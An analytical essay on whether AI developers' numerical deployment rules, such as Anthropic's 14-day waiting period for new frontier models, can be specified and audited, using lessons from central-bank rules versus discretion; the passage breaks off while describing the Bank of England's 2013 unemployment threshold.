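# Numerical rules that AI developers set in advance for deployment decisions, and whether they can be audited

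## What a numerical response rule for AI deployment is

A numerical response rule is a published rule, set in advance, that specifies what action to take on an AI system when a chosen measure reaches a given value. The action might be to delay a release, restrict who may use a system, or withdraw it. The measure might be a test score, a rate of incidents, an estimate of risk, or a count of days. The alternative is discretion, which means deciding each case on its merits as it arises. Central banks and nuclear regulators have long experience with numerical rules. AI developers have only begun to write them, and most of what they have published so far uses words where such a rule would use a number.

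On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted a numerical rule. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, work on security, safety and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which he thinks may soon be able to run without human involvement or understanding.

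Amodei also wants the law to impose a longer wait on frontier developers, those that build the most capable models. He suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with a qualified agency able to extend it substantially. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter and says the company may add days over time. Amodei argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

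In the same essay, he also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. This delay is discretionary because, although it has a date, the company can extend it based on its own judgment of its progress.

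### The parts of a rule

A numerical response rule needs to specify six things: the measure, the threshold, the response, the exceptions, who decides, and how the rule may change. Anthropic's waiting-period rule is short enough to check against all six.

The rule has two measures, and only one is a number. The first is days since the end of training, with a threshold of 14. The second is whether the new model advances the frontier of capabilities, which determines whether the wait applies at all. The sentence that sets the rule contains no test for this and no margin, and it leaves unclear whether Amodei means Anthropic's own frontier or the whole industry's. Developers often improve their models in small steps, and a run of models each slightly better than the last might never trigger a wait. The proposed law has the same gap, since it would cover a model with "significantly greater capabilities".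 Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, had to fill this gap before he could estimate what the legal version would achieve. He assumed, generously by his own account, that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement.

The end of training also needs a definition. A model usually goes through further rounds of training after pretraining, and a developer could use an intermediate version before those rounds finish.

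During a 14-day wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. But the wait recurs with each new model, so the delays add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Lifland estimated the effect on earlier milestones. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For waits of 60 to 90 days, his estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland's numbers are medians of wide distributions, and both sets of estimates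 rest on the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposed that there would be six more generations of Claude before the point of no return. He multiplied six by 14 days, got 84 days, and found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Lifland, by contrast, calls the wait non-negligible and thinks it is useful as practice. They could have this argument only because Anthropic published a number, since a promise to be careful can't be used to calculate a total wait.

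The response restricts only one use of the model inside one company, and it would not stop Anthropic from selling the model to customers on the third day.

The exceptions are harder to define. Mathur lists better pretraining data and better reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model trains by earning rewards) among the steps Anthropic is taking to improve alignment, but much of a model's capability also comes from these. If a new model spends its first week improving them, that could count as either exempt safety work or barred capability work. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company draws this line for itself, though it grants that Amodei mentioned an evaluator who could judge it.

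The only decision-maker mentioned in the sentence that sets the rule is "we". Under the proposed law, an agency would at least control the length of the wait.

Amodei calls the wait an experiment and expects the number of days to go up if it changes. Neither Reuters nor Mathur reports an end date for the experiment, a notice period, or any bar on lowering the number. Terms for amending the rule matter to a drafter because Anthropic has already dropped one 2023 commitment without flagging the removal in its main version history, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A marked-up PDF on the same page did discuss the removal.

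### From a promise to a full rule

Commitments about AI differ in how many of these parts they contain, and one can put them on a scale.

The loosest kind of commitment is a general promise of care. Amodei (2026) wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic had tried to put caution ahead of speed and prudence ahead of profit. In November he went slightly further, writing that he believes AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment includes a drastic response, but the trigger is a belief inside the company, and outsiders cannot tell when it has changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei would notice that he was wrong and then stop.

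An if-then commitment has a trigger that someone could in principle test. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes its form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to do this. In his example, the capability is advising a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get hold of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it can meet neither condition, it should not keep the model. These conditions are stated in words rather than numbers, and two honest people could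 look at the same test results and disagree about whether "substantial", "reliably" or "highly unlikely" applies.

A developer can also set a number without committing to a response. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes in its risk policy quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize" to manage safety. The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under that wording, xAI could cross one of its own thresholds without responding.

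A proposal from OpenAI has nearly the opposite gap. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to share a measure called perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts text. One gives the model a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) that it has not seen in training, and records the probability p that it assigned to each correct token before seeing it. The logarithm of perplexity is then

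L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

and a lower value means better prediction. OpenAI's published values, as listed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appearing below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, and admits that OpenAI does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. So he has a measure to two decimal places and a response, which is to hold there. What he does not have is a limit. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he leaves both the first limit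 and the milestone to a future industry standard.

A fully specified rule has every part filled in. Anthropic's wait could become one. The version below is an illustration, and apart from the 14 days its numbers are invented:

> A model advances the frontier if it beats Anthropic's previous best score on test T by at least 3 points, with an outside evaluator running the test. For 14 days after the last training step, no computing job that contributes to another model's data, design or training may call the new model. Jobs are exempt if they are on a list that the evaluator approved before training ended. The evaluator reads the job logs and publishes a finding by day 21. If a barred job ran, the 14 days start again. Anthropic may change these terms with 60 days' public notice, but no change applies to a model already in training.

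One could quarrel with every number in it. It would be much harder to quarrel afterwards about whether Anthropic had kept it.

### Safety frameworks

Most of AI developers' published commitments fall in the middle of this scale and appear in documents called safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's policy on severe risks, which lists capability levels and the safeguards required at each. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven describe elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

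OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is typical in form. It describes High and Critical levels for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A biological capability is High, for instance, if the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known threat, and OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is an if-then commitment that states the capability, the response and the test of adequacy without using a number for any of them.

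Microsoft explains in its framework that it chose qualitative thresholds over numerical ones because they are more flexible while the understanding of how to assess these risks is still immature. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends the vagueness on grounds of speed. Rigorous risk management could take decades to mature, so he would have companies treat early commitments like an early software release: publish something rough, find its faults and revise it. He asks critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions. This seems a fair defence of a first version, but it gets weaker with each revision. Karnofsky presents roughness as a stage, so a fourth version as vague as the first would count against the company that wrote it.

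Revising these frameworks also cannot change the fact that the risks they address are often impossible to measure directly. The ideal test of Karnofsky's weapons example would give novices a model and some equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody will run that test, so developers mostly test models on easier tasks and argue that a model that fails those is still far from being able to do the dangerous one. Because these tests measure performance only on the easier tasks, a company may reasonably hesitate to bind itself to a number from them.

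The law requires little more of developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. The European Union's code of practice goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers. The provisions METR quotes from the two texts do not give any numerical values.

On 30 November, Amodei asked for a law to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, with sufficient safeguards demonstrated at each successive threshold, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Both proposals are if-then commitments that do not yet specify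 the "if".

### Will it hold?

A fully specified rule may still not work. That also depends on whether the developer will want to follow it, whether outsiders can see that the developer followed it, and what happens if the developer did not. People often use the word "credible" for all three, but a rule can do well on one and badly on the others.

A plan that is best for the planner when announced may no longer be best when it must be carried out. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the 14-day wait is vulnerable to it. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. If that continues, Anthropic will lose more progress for each day without its newest model than it did the last time. It would then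 be most tempted to skip the wait in the very situation Amodei designed it for. Competition adds to the temptation, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei calls even six weeks a substantial delay for this reason, and Häggström reads him as unwilling to adopt the 60 to 90 days unless rivals do the same.

A company that resists the temptation may still be unable to prove it. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, so no outsider can confirm that it was delayed. It also says that Amodei's essay names no one to check the 14 days and promises no log of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could conceivably keep such a log. It has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee, who could read it.

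Suppose that one of them did, and found that a research team had used the new model on day nine. The wait is voluntary, so embarrassment looks like the only likely consequence. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, since a single company that ignores them can put the public at risk. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the audits in Amodei's proposed law, which he supports, and asks how they would be enforced. There may already be a modest way to enforce the 14-day wait. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, and California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Skipping the wait probably does not breach state law while the commitment rests on an essay, but it probably would if Anthropic wrote the wait into its framework.

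## Deciding whether to be bound: rules against discretion

One argument against rules is that they only take options away, because a developer with discretion can do anything a rule would have required, or something else if that looks better at the time. According to the abstract of *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, supporters of monetary rules faced the same objection until 1977, because a central bank with discretion could always choose the policy that a good rule would prescribe.

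Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this objection is flawed because having an option can hurt a policymaker when other people know about it. Their simplest example is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. Even if the government announces that it will never build any, people who understand its position will build houses anyway, and the army engineers will then build the dams and levees. If the government could bind itself to refuse, nobody would build there, and it would have no houses to protect.

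Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. But hardly anyone proposes deciding patent policy on that basis, because inventors would expect to lose protection and would invent less.

Nobody in these examples is foolish or malicious, and Kydland and Prescott say that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for discretion to fail. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no one's interests conflict. The Nobel Prize summary of Kydland and Prescott's work (2004) calls it a fundamental problem in many policy decisions, including tax and monetary policy.

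The mathematics shows when the problem arises. Take two periods, with government policies g₁ and g₂, public decisions x₁ and x₂, and a measure S of how well things turn out. A government choosing g₂ in the second period treats x₁ as settled. A government choosing g₂ in advance would also count this term:

(∂x₁/∂g₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

Two factors determine whether deciding late gives a worse result than the best plan made in advance. The first is how much people change what they do today because of the policy they expect tomorrow. The second is how much that change matters, both directly and through later decisions. If either factor is zero, deciding late does no harm. Otherwise the result is worse, because a policymaker who decides late ignores how expectations of the policy affected earlier behavior.

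### Applying the argument to a release

Applying Kydland and Prescott's result to a model release is an analogy, and it holds only where somebody acts on the developer's promise before the release decision. A regulator might put off stricter rules because a developer has promised to hold back any model that passes a threshold. A safety researcher might take a job there, or a rival might slow down. When a model later passes the threshold, these people have already acted, so the developer can release it and keep much of the benefit it gained from the promise. If they expect this, they will not rely on the promise, and even a developer that meant it will lose their cooperation.

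The flood plain example has a closer parallel inside the company. Sales staff sign up customers for a launch date, and investors value the company on the expected revenue. The more people plan around the launch, the more a delay costs, and the more likely managers are to find a reason for an exception.

The analogy is weakest on motives. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model wants what the public wants. A developer keeps the profit from a release but bears only part of any harm, so it might break a promise out of ordinary self-interest, even without time inconsistency. The public therefore has more reason to want the developer bound by a rule, though the developer has less reason to adopt one.

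Kydland and Prescott advised choosing simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and making the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. A frontier developer can go through several models in that time, so it would need a shorter delay, but it would still need one, because a developer that can change its rule on the day of the decision still has discretion.

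### Reputation in place of a binding rule

A developer might reply that it needs no formal constraint, because breaking its word would cost it the trust of everyone it deals with. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how far this reply succeeds for a central bank. In their model the bank bears a cost in each period of

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

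where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, *a* measures how harmful inflation is, and *b* measures the benefit of a surprise, such as lower unemployment. A bank with discretion chooses π = b/a. People expect this, so there is no surprise and no benefit, and the bank bears a cost of b²/2a. If it could commit to zero inflation, it would bear no cost at all.

But once people expect zero inflation, the bank can gain b²/2a by inflating. Barro and Gordon call this gain the temptation. They suppose that if the bank inflates, people punish it by expecting the discretionary rate for one period. The bank then loses b²/2a, but one period later, so it discounts the loss by a factor q, which is less than one. This discounted loss, which they call the enforcement, is always smaller than the temptation, so reputation cannot sustain a promise of zero inflation in this model.

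It can sustain a weaker promise. The lowest inflation rate that the bank would actually deliver is

π* = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

This is about 5% of the discretionary rate when q = 0.9 and a third of it when q = 0.5. By analogy, a short wait that a developer will keep can be worth more than a long one it will abandon under pressure.

These results depend on how long people distrust a policymaker who breaks a promise. A longer punishment would support a stricter promise, but Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to say which length would prevail. Reputation supports only weaker promises when the policymaker cares less about the future, as they expect in wartime. It fails altogether if everyone knows when the last round will be. In that round the policymaker has no reputation left to protect, so it cheats. Everyone expects this, so it gains nothing by keeping its promise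 in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A developer that thinks its next model will decide the AI race is close to the last round of a repeated game. It has the least reason to protect its reputation when it holds the model that outsiders most want it to handle carefully.

### What makes compliance worthwhile

One can also compare temptation and enforcement for a single release, adding a financial penalty and the chance of getting away with breaking the rule. The numbers below are in arbitrary units and are not estimates for any company.

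Suppose a model passes the threshold, and the delay that the rule requires would cost the developer C = 30. If outsiders learn of a breach, the developer loses R = 20 in reputation. It has also deposited a bond B, which it forfeits if outsiders detect a breach and gets back otherwise. They detect a breach with probability p. A developer that cares only about these costs complies if

p(R + B) ≥ C

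Without a bond it will not comply even when detection is certain, because 20 is less than 30. The smallest bond that changes its mind is C/p − R:

| Chance of detecting a breach (p) | Smallest sufficient bond (B) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 100 |

Reducing the chance of detection from certainty to one half quadruples the bond. Audits and penalties are therefore substitutes, and a developer that dislikes risking a large sum has a reason to welcome a good auditor. An audit that raises p from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the bond by 60 units, whereas going from 0.5 to certainty cuts it by 30. It is encouraging that early improvements in detection reduce the bond the most, since they are probably also the easiest to make.

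The substitution between bond and audit has limits. No bond is large enough if nobody can detect a breach, and a bond below 10 is too small even if the audit is certain to detect one (p = 1).

Auditors also make mistakes. Barro and Gordon consider a public that cannot fully distinguish a central bank's choices from bad luck, so a bank sometimes loses its reputation without cheating. If auditors accuse a compliant developer with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f)(R + B) ≥ C. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the bond must rise from 40 to 55.

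The inequality treats C as fixed, although most of the cost of a delay comes from what rivals do in the meantime. It also covers only one release. A developer that breaks its rule on three releases in a row, with an independent 50% chance of detection each time, has an 87.5% chance of being caught at least once. But repetition can also weaken the incentive to follow the rule, since a developer that has already lost its good reputation has less to lose by breaking the rule again.

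The inequality's largest omission is whether delaying prevents any harm. It gives the conditions under which a developer will delay, whether or not the delay is useful. If the threshold is bad, a large bond and a perfect auditor would only ensure that the developer reliably delays without preventing harm.

### The case for discretion

Defenders of discretion start from the fact that nobody can foresee every circumstance. The economist John Taylor took this seriously while proposing what became the best-known rule in monetary policy. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, gave this formula for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US Federal Reserve steers:

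r = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here π is inflation over the previous four quarters and y is the percentage by which national output exceeds its trend. With inflation at its 2% target and output on trend, the interest rate is 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4%. Each extra percentage point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points.

Taylor suggested that the Federal Reserve's staff put the formula's result in the briefing books for each meeting, alongside the forecasts and other indicators, so that officials could compare their decision with it. He did not want them to follow the formula mechanically, and his main example was the oil shock after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Oil rose from $21 a barrel in late July to $46 in mid-October and pushed up prices generally. The Federal Reserve would have had to raise interest rates if it had followed the formula literally. Taylor thought this would have been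 a mistake because the rise in prices looked temporary. The current price of oil had gone up by about $25, but the price for delivery at the end of 1991 had gone up by only about $4.

An AI developer can expect surprises of this kind. It might find that a model passed a threshold because of a fault in the test, or that withdrawing an older model would leave hospitals without a tool they depend on. But the evidence for Taylor's exception came from a futures market that the Federal Reserve did not run, and anyone could look up the price, whereas a developer that declares its own alarm false usually relies on its own analysis.

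Treating the number as a guide also gives up most of the commitment. The number still has some value as a benchmark that makes departures visible. Hetzel (2026), in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, complains that officials who describe their policy in terms of discretion can blame any instability on some special outside factor. If they had stated a rule, they would have to debate whether the rule was at fault. A developer could get this benefit by publishing what its number implied, what it did instead, and why.

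A company may also bind itself to a poor measure. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which shares its title with the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, grants that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but concludes that binding commitments are harder to get right than its author had supposed. AI changes quickly, and an old promise can force a company to spend effort on things that no longer help safety. It can also encourage what the essay calls goodharting, or working to improve a score until it stops tracking what people cared about. This objection is strong against a permanent number but weaker against one with an expiry date, because the company has to live with a mistake only until the next revision.

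Developers' strongest objection to binding rules is probably that they might have to stop alone. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes AI development as a possible collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot afford better practices by themselves. If one company stops while its rivals continue, it alone bears the losses from the delay and may prevent very little, because someone else develops the dangerous capability anyway. Stopping may even make things worse if that company was the most careful one.

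### Rules with conditions

Supporters of rules can answer much of this by writing conditions into them. In *Inflationary Finance Under Discretion and Rules*, Barro (1982) distinguishes simple rules from fully contingent ones, which specify a different action for each set of circumstances. Contingent rules can keep some useful flexibility that simple rules give up. In the contingent version of Barro and Gordon's model, the central bank produces surprisingly high inflation when this is unusually valuable, as in a war. It makes up for this with surprisingly low inflation in ordinary times, even at the risk of a recession, so that on average people expect no surprise. Barro and Gordon call this investing in credibility.

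In such a model, the public has to be able to tell a real emergency from an excuse. A developer that writes an exception for "exceptional circumstances" but alone decides when these exist has kept its discretion. An exception that applies when a named outside body certifies that a test was faulty is much closer to a contingent rule.

Nobody can write down every contingency, though, and a rule that tried to cover them all would be too complicated to check. In a chapter on this trade-off, Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland accept that the ideal policy in any given economic model responds to every shock, but ask whether a real central bank could carry it out. They prefer a simple rule that does reasonably well across many models to one that is perfect in a single model. That seems right for AI too, because no one has a model of the risks that deserves much confidence.

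The if-then commitments in safety frameworks are already contingent rules. As the Carnegie Endowment primer notes, people can accept them without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent. Someone who thinks a capability is decades away should expect to give up little by promising to stop when it arrives.

A promise can also depend on what rivals do. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. Under it, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers receive a notice and do the same. The developer of the failed model contains it, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed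 safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, each more binding than the last:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers all hire the same auditor, and agree to pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

The scheme lowers C in the inequality. If the delay costs the developer 12 instead of 30 when its rivals stop too, the necessary bond falls from 40 to 4, assuming a 50% chance of detection. The scheme should also make developers more willing to report a bad result, because reporting it no longer puts them behind their rivals.

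The scheme also gives a company a strong incentive to argue that its own model is not "similar" to the one that failed, since it has to stop because of another company's test result. Alaga and Schuett develop the response to a failed test well, but they don't specify how to measure similarity or set a number for the failure threshold. They call the threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. They want it high enough that pauses are rare, but low enough to catch dangerous models.

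Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett single out the law as a problem to solve before developers can coordinate. They think it might help to send the notices through a third party, such as a shared auditor.

A developer can avoid some of this by making a conditional promise on its own, for instance to wait 60 days after training once two named rivals have published the same promise. If each company's promise takes effect only after the others' have, none ever will. The companies can avoid this by using a common start date, triggered when the last of them publishes.

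### What a published number signals

Even a developer that intends to keep its rule has to convince other people, who know that an insincere developer would publish the same words. Political scientists study this problem under the name "costly signals". *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies four kinds of costly signals to AI. They come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which derives them from when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender later does.

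| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost later | Investment in more interpretable models |

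CSET's general definition of a costly signal is one whose sender loses something if it backs down. Strictly, this excludes signals that cost the same whether or not the sender keeps its promise. For example, a company that has built an expensive testing laboratory has spent the money even if it later ignores the results.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and installment costs are poor ways to do this because they do not change what a country will want to do once it has the power. An aggressive country would willingly accept them, since it has even more to gain from being trusted for a while. The same should hold for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and neither kind of cost appears in the compliance inequality.

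Quek's experiments were more favorable to these signals. He found that all four kinds could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. The two results are compatible, because Quek measured whether people find a signal believable, while Patell and Guest ask whether people would be right to believe it.

By itself, a published number does only one of the things on the list, which is to bind the developer. It does this better than a promise in words, because a breach is easier to recognise and harder to explain away. In the inequality, that raises p and probably R, but p rises only if outsiders can see the measurement. If only the company knows the test score, even a precise threshold binds it hardly more than a promise in words would.

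The other signals need separate arrangements. Paying for outside evaluators every year is an installment cost, which does little to change incentives directly but may improve detection. The bond B is a reducible cost, since the developer pays it in advance and gets it back by complying. Patell and Guest discuss a version for governments, in which a country places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its word. They consider this one of the more promising signals but note that it has little precedent.

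They also warn that if AI produces enormous economic growth, a penalty that looks very large today may look trivial later. In the example above, a bond of 10 was enough when detection was certain and a delay cost 30. If a later model is so valuable that the same delay costs 300, and the loss of reputation stays at 20, the bond has to be 280. A developer could set the bond as a share of its revenue or market value, so that the penalty grows as delays become more costly.

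## How numerical rules have fared in monetary and budget policy

Central banks and governments have published numerical rules for decades, so readers can check what they did when the numbers became inconvenient. The four cases below are two promises about interest rates and two limits on government borrowing.

### The Federal Reserve and 6.5% unemployment

By 2012 the Federal Reserve had held its main interest rate near zero for almost four years and could hardly cut it further. It could still encourage borrowing by persuading people that the rate would stay low, a technique called forward guidance. At first it tied this guidance to a date. In September 2012, Ben Bernanke said that exceptionally low rates would probably be warranted at least through mid-2015 (Federal Reserve, *Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, 2012).

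In December the Federal Reserve (2012) switched to numbers. It expected to keep the rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as three conditions held:

- Unemployment was above 6.5%.
- Its projection for inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%.
- Longer-term expectations of inflation remained "well anchored".

The third condition has no number, and the policy committee added that it would consider other information about jobs, prices and financial markets. Bernanke later said, in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* (2013), that the numbers were "thresholds, not triggers". Once unemployment fell to 6.5%, the committee would consider raising the rate but would not have to. The guidance therefore ruled out an early rise but did not specify what the committee would do after a threshold was reached.

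Unemployment fell much faster than the committee had expected. In projections that the Federal Reserve (2012) compiled for the December meeting, most officials expected a rate between 6.8 and 7.3% at the end of 2014 and between 6.0 and 6.6% at the end of 2015. The rate was already 7% in November 2013. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2014) reported a rate of 6.3% for April 2014, which was below the threshold.

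The committee changed its guidance twice before then. In December 2013 it said that the rate would probably stay near zero "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. A reporter asked Bernanke why he did not pick another number. He replied that unemployment was probably the best single indicator of the labor market, but that below 6.5% the committee also wanted to look at hiring, resignations, vacancies, wages and labor force participation, which a second unemployment threshold could not express.

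In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the Federal Reserve (2014) dropped its 6.5% unemployment threshold and promised to assess "a wide range of information" instead. It said that its intentions had not changed. Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke, explained in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014) that the threshold had been easy to agree on because officials knew that they were far from full employment when unemployment was above 6.5%. As unemployment approached that level, people wanted to know what would happen once it fell below it. According to Fox Business' *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*, every voting member agreed to replace the thresholds, but Narayana Kocherlakota voted against the new statement because he thought part of it weakened the commitment to bring inflation back up to 2%.

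The Federal Reserve raised the rate on 17 December 2015 (Federal Reserve, 2015). Unemployment was then 5% (PBS, *Watch live Fed Chair Janet Yellen news conference*) and had been below the threshold for about 20 months, so the committee had done what it said it would do. This was easy, because it had little wish to raise the rate sooner. In December 2013, 15 of its 17 participants expected no rise before 2015.

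Economists have disagreed about whether the number was useful. *Leaning Against the Data* (Doh, Gruber and Song, 2022) tests whether officials talked differently about the economy after they set a threshold. It scores each speech by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and dividing by the speech's length, then compares the scores with changes in private forecasts. In the two years before the threshold, officials sounded more positive when forecasters lowered their predictions for unemployment. Afterwards the relationship weakened from −0.019 to −0.008 and was no longer statistically significant.

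Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Federal Reserve, said in November 2012 that unemployment would need to fall to around 6.5% to justify raising rates, provided inflation stayed low. In February 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, he pointed out that some of the fall came from people giving up looking for work. William Dudley of the New York Federal Reserve had argued strongly for the threshold, but by September 2013 he was pointing to the share of the population with a job, which had barely improved.

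The statistical evidence is weaker than the examples. The two estimates differ by 0.011, and their standard errors are 0.009 and 0.008. If the two periods are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.012, so the change could easily be due to chance. Doh and colleagues also examined whether investors stopped reacting to good news about jobs and describe that evidence as somewhat mixed.

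Rosengren and Dudley may also have been right. People were leaving the labor force, so the fall in the unemployment rate exaggerated the recovery. A developer could have equally good reasons to discount a test score, but those reasons would be more convincing if the developer had published them before the test.

Doh and colleagues suggest that the threshold was "too precise" to be credible and that vaguer language might work better. Vaguer language may suit a central bank that mainly wants to inform investors, but it is a poor way to limit an institution's choices. The Federal Reserve could instead have named a second measure in 2012, such as the share of the population with a job, and said how it would weigh the two.

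Using a theoretical model, Harrison, Boneva and Waldron took a more favorable view of thresholds in *Threshold-based forward guidance* (2018). They found that a threshold can stimulate the economy while limiting the time inconsistency of the promise, and that well-chosen thresholds do better than a date alone. But the central bank has to explain how to interpret the thresholds as well as state their values, because otherwise the same values are consistent with more than one set of expectations. In a 2015 Bank Underground post, *Hedging the zero bound with threshold-based forward guidance*, they cautioned that they had not evaluated the real policies, which central banks tended to present as clarifying their behavior rather than as stimulus.

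Feroli, Greenlaw and colleagues (2017), in *Language after liftoff*, also preferred guidance based on data, and thought that the Federal Reserve had relied too much on dates. Jerome Powell, then a Federal Reserve governor, summed up their lesson in *Discussion of the paper "Language after Liftoff"* (2016) as data-based guidance being mostly good and time-based guidance mostly bad. In this case, though, the date was the better guide. Interest rates rose within six months of the date in the "at least through mid-2015" guidance, but 20 months after unemployment reached the 6.5% threshold. This is only one episode, but it gives some support to simple waiting periods.

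### The Bank of England and 7% unemployment

The Bank of England adopted a similar rule in August 2013. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, intended not to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until the headline unemployment rate had fallen to "a threshold of 7%" (Bank of England, *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting*, 2013).

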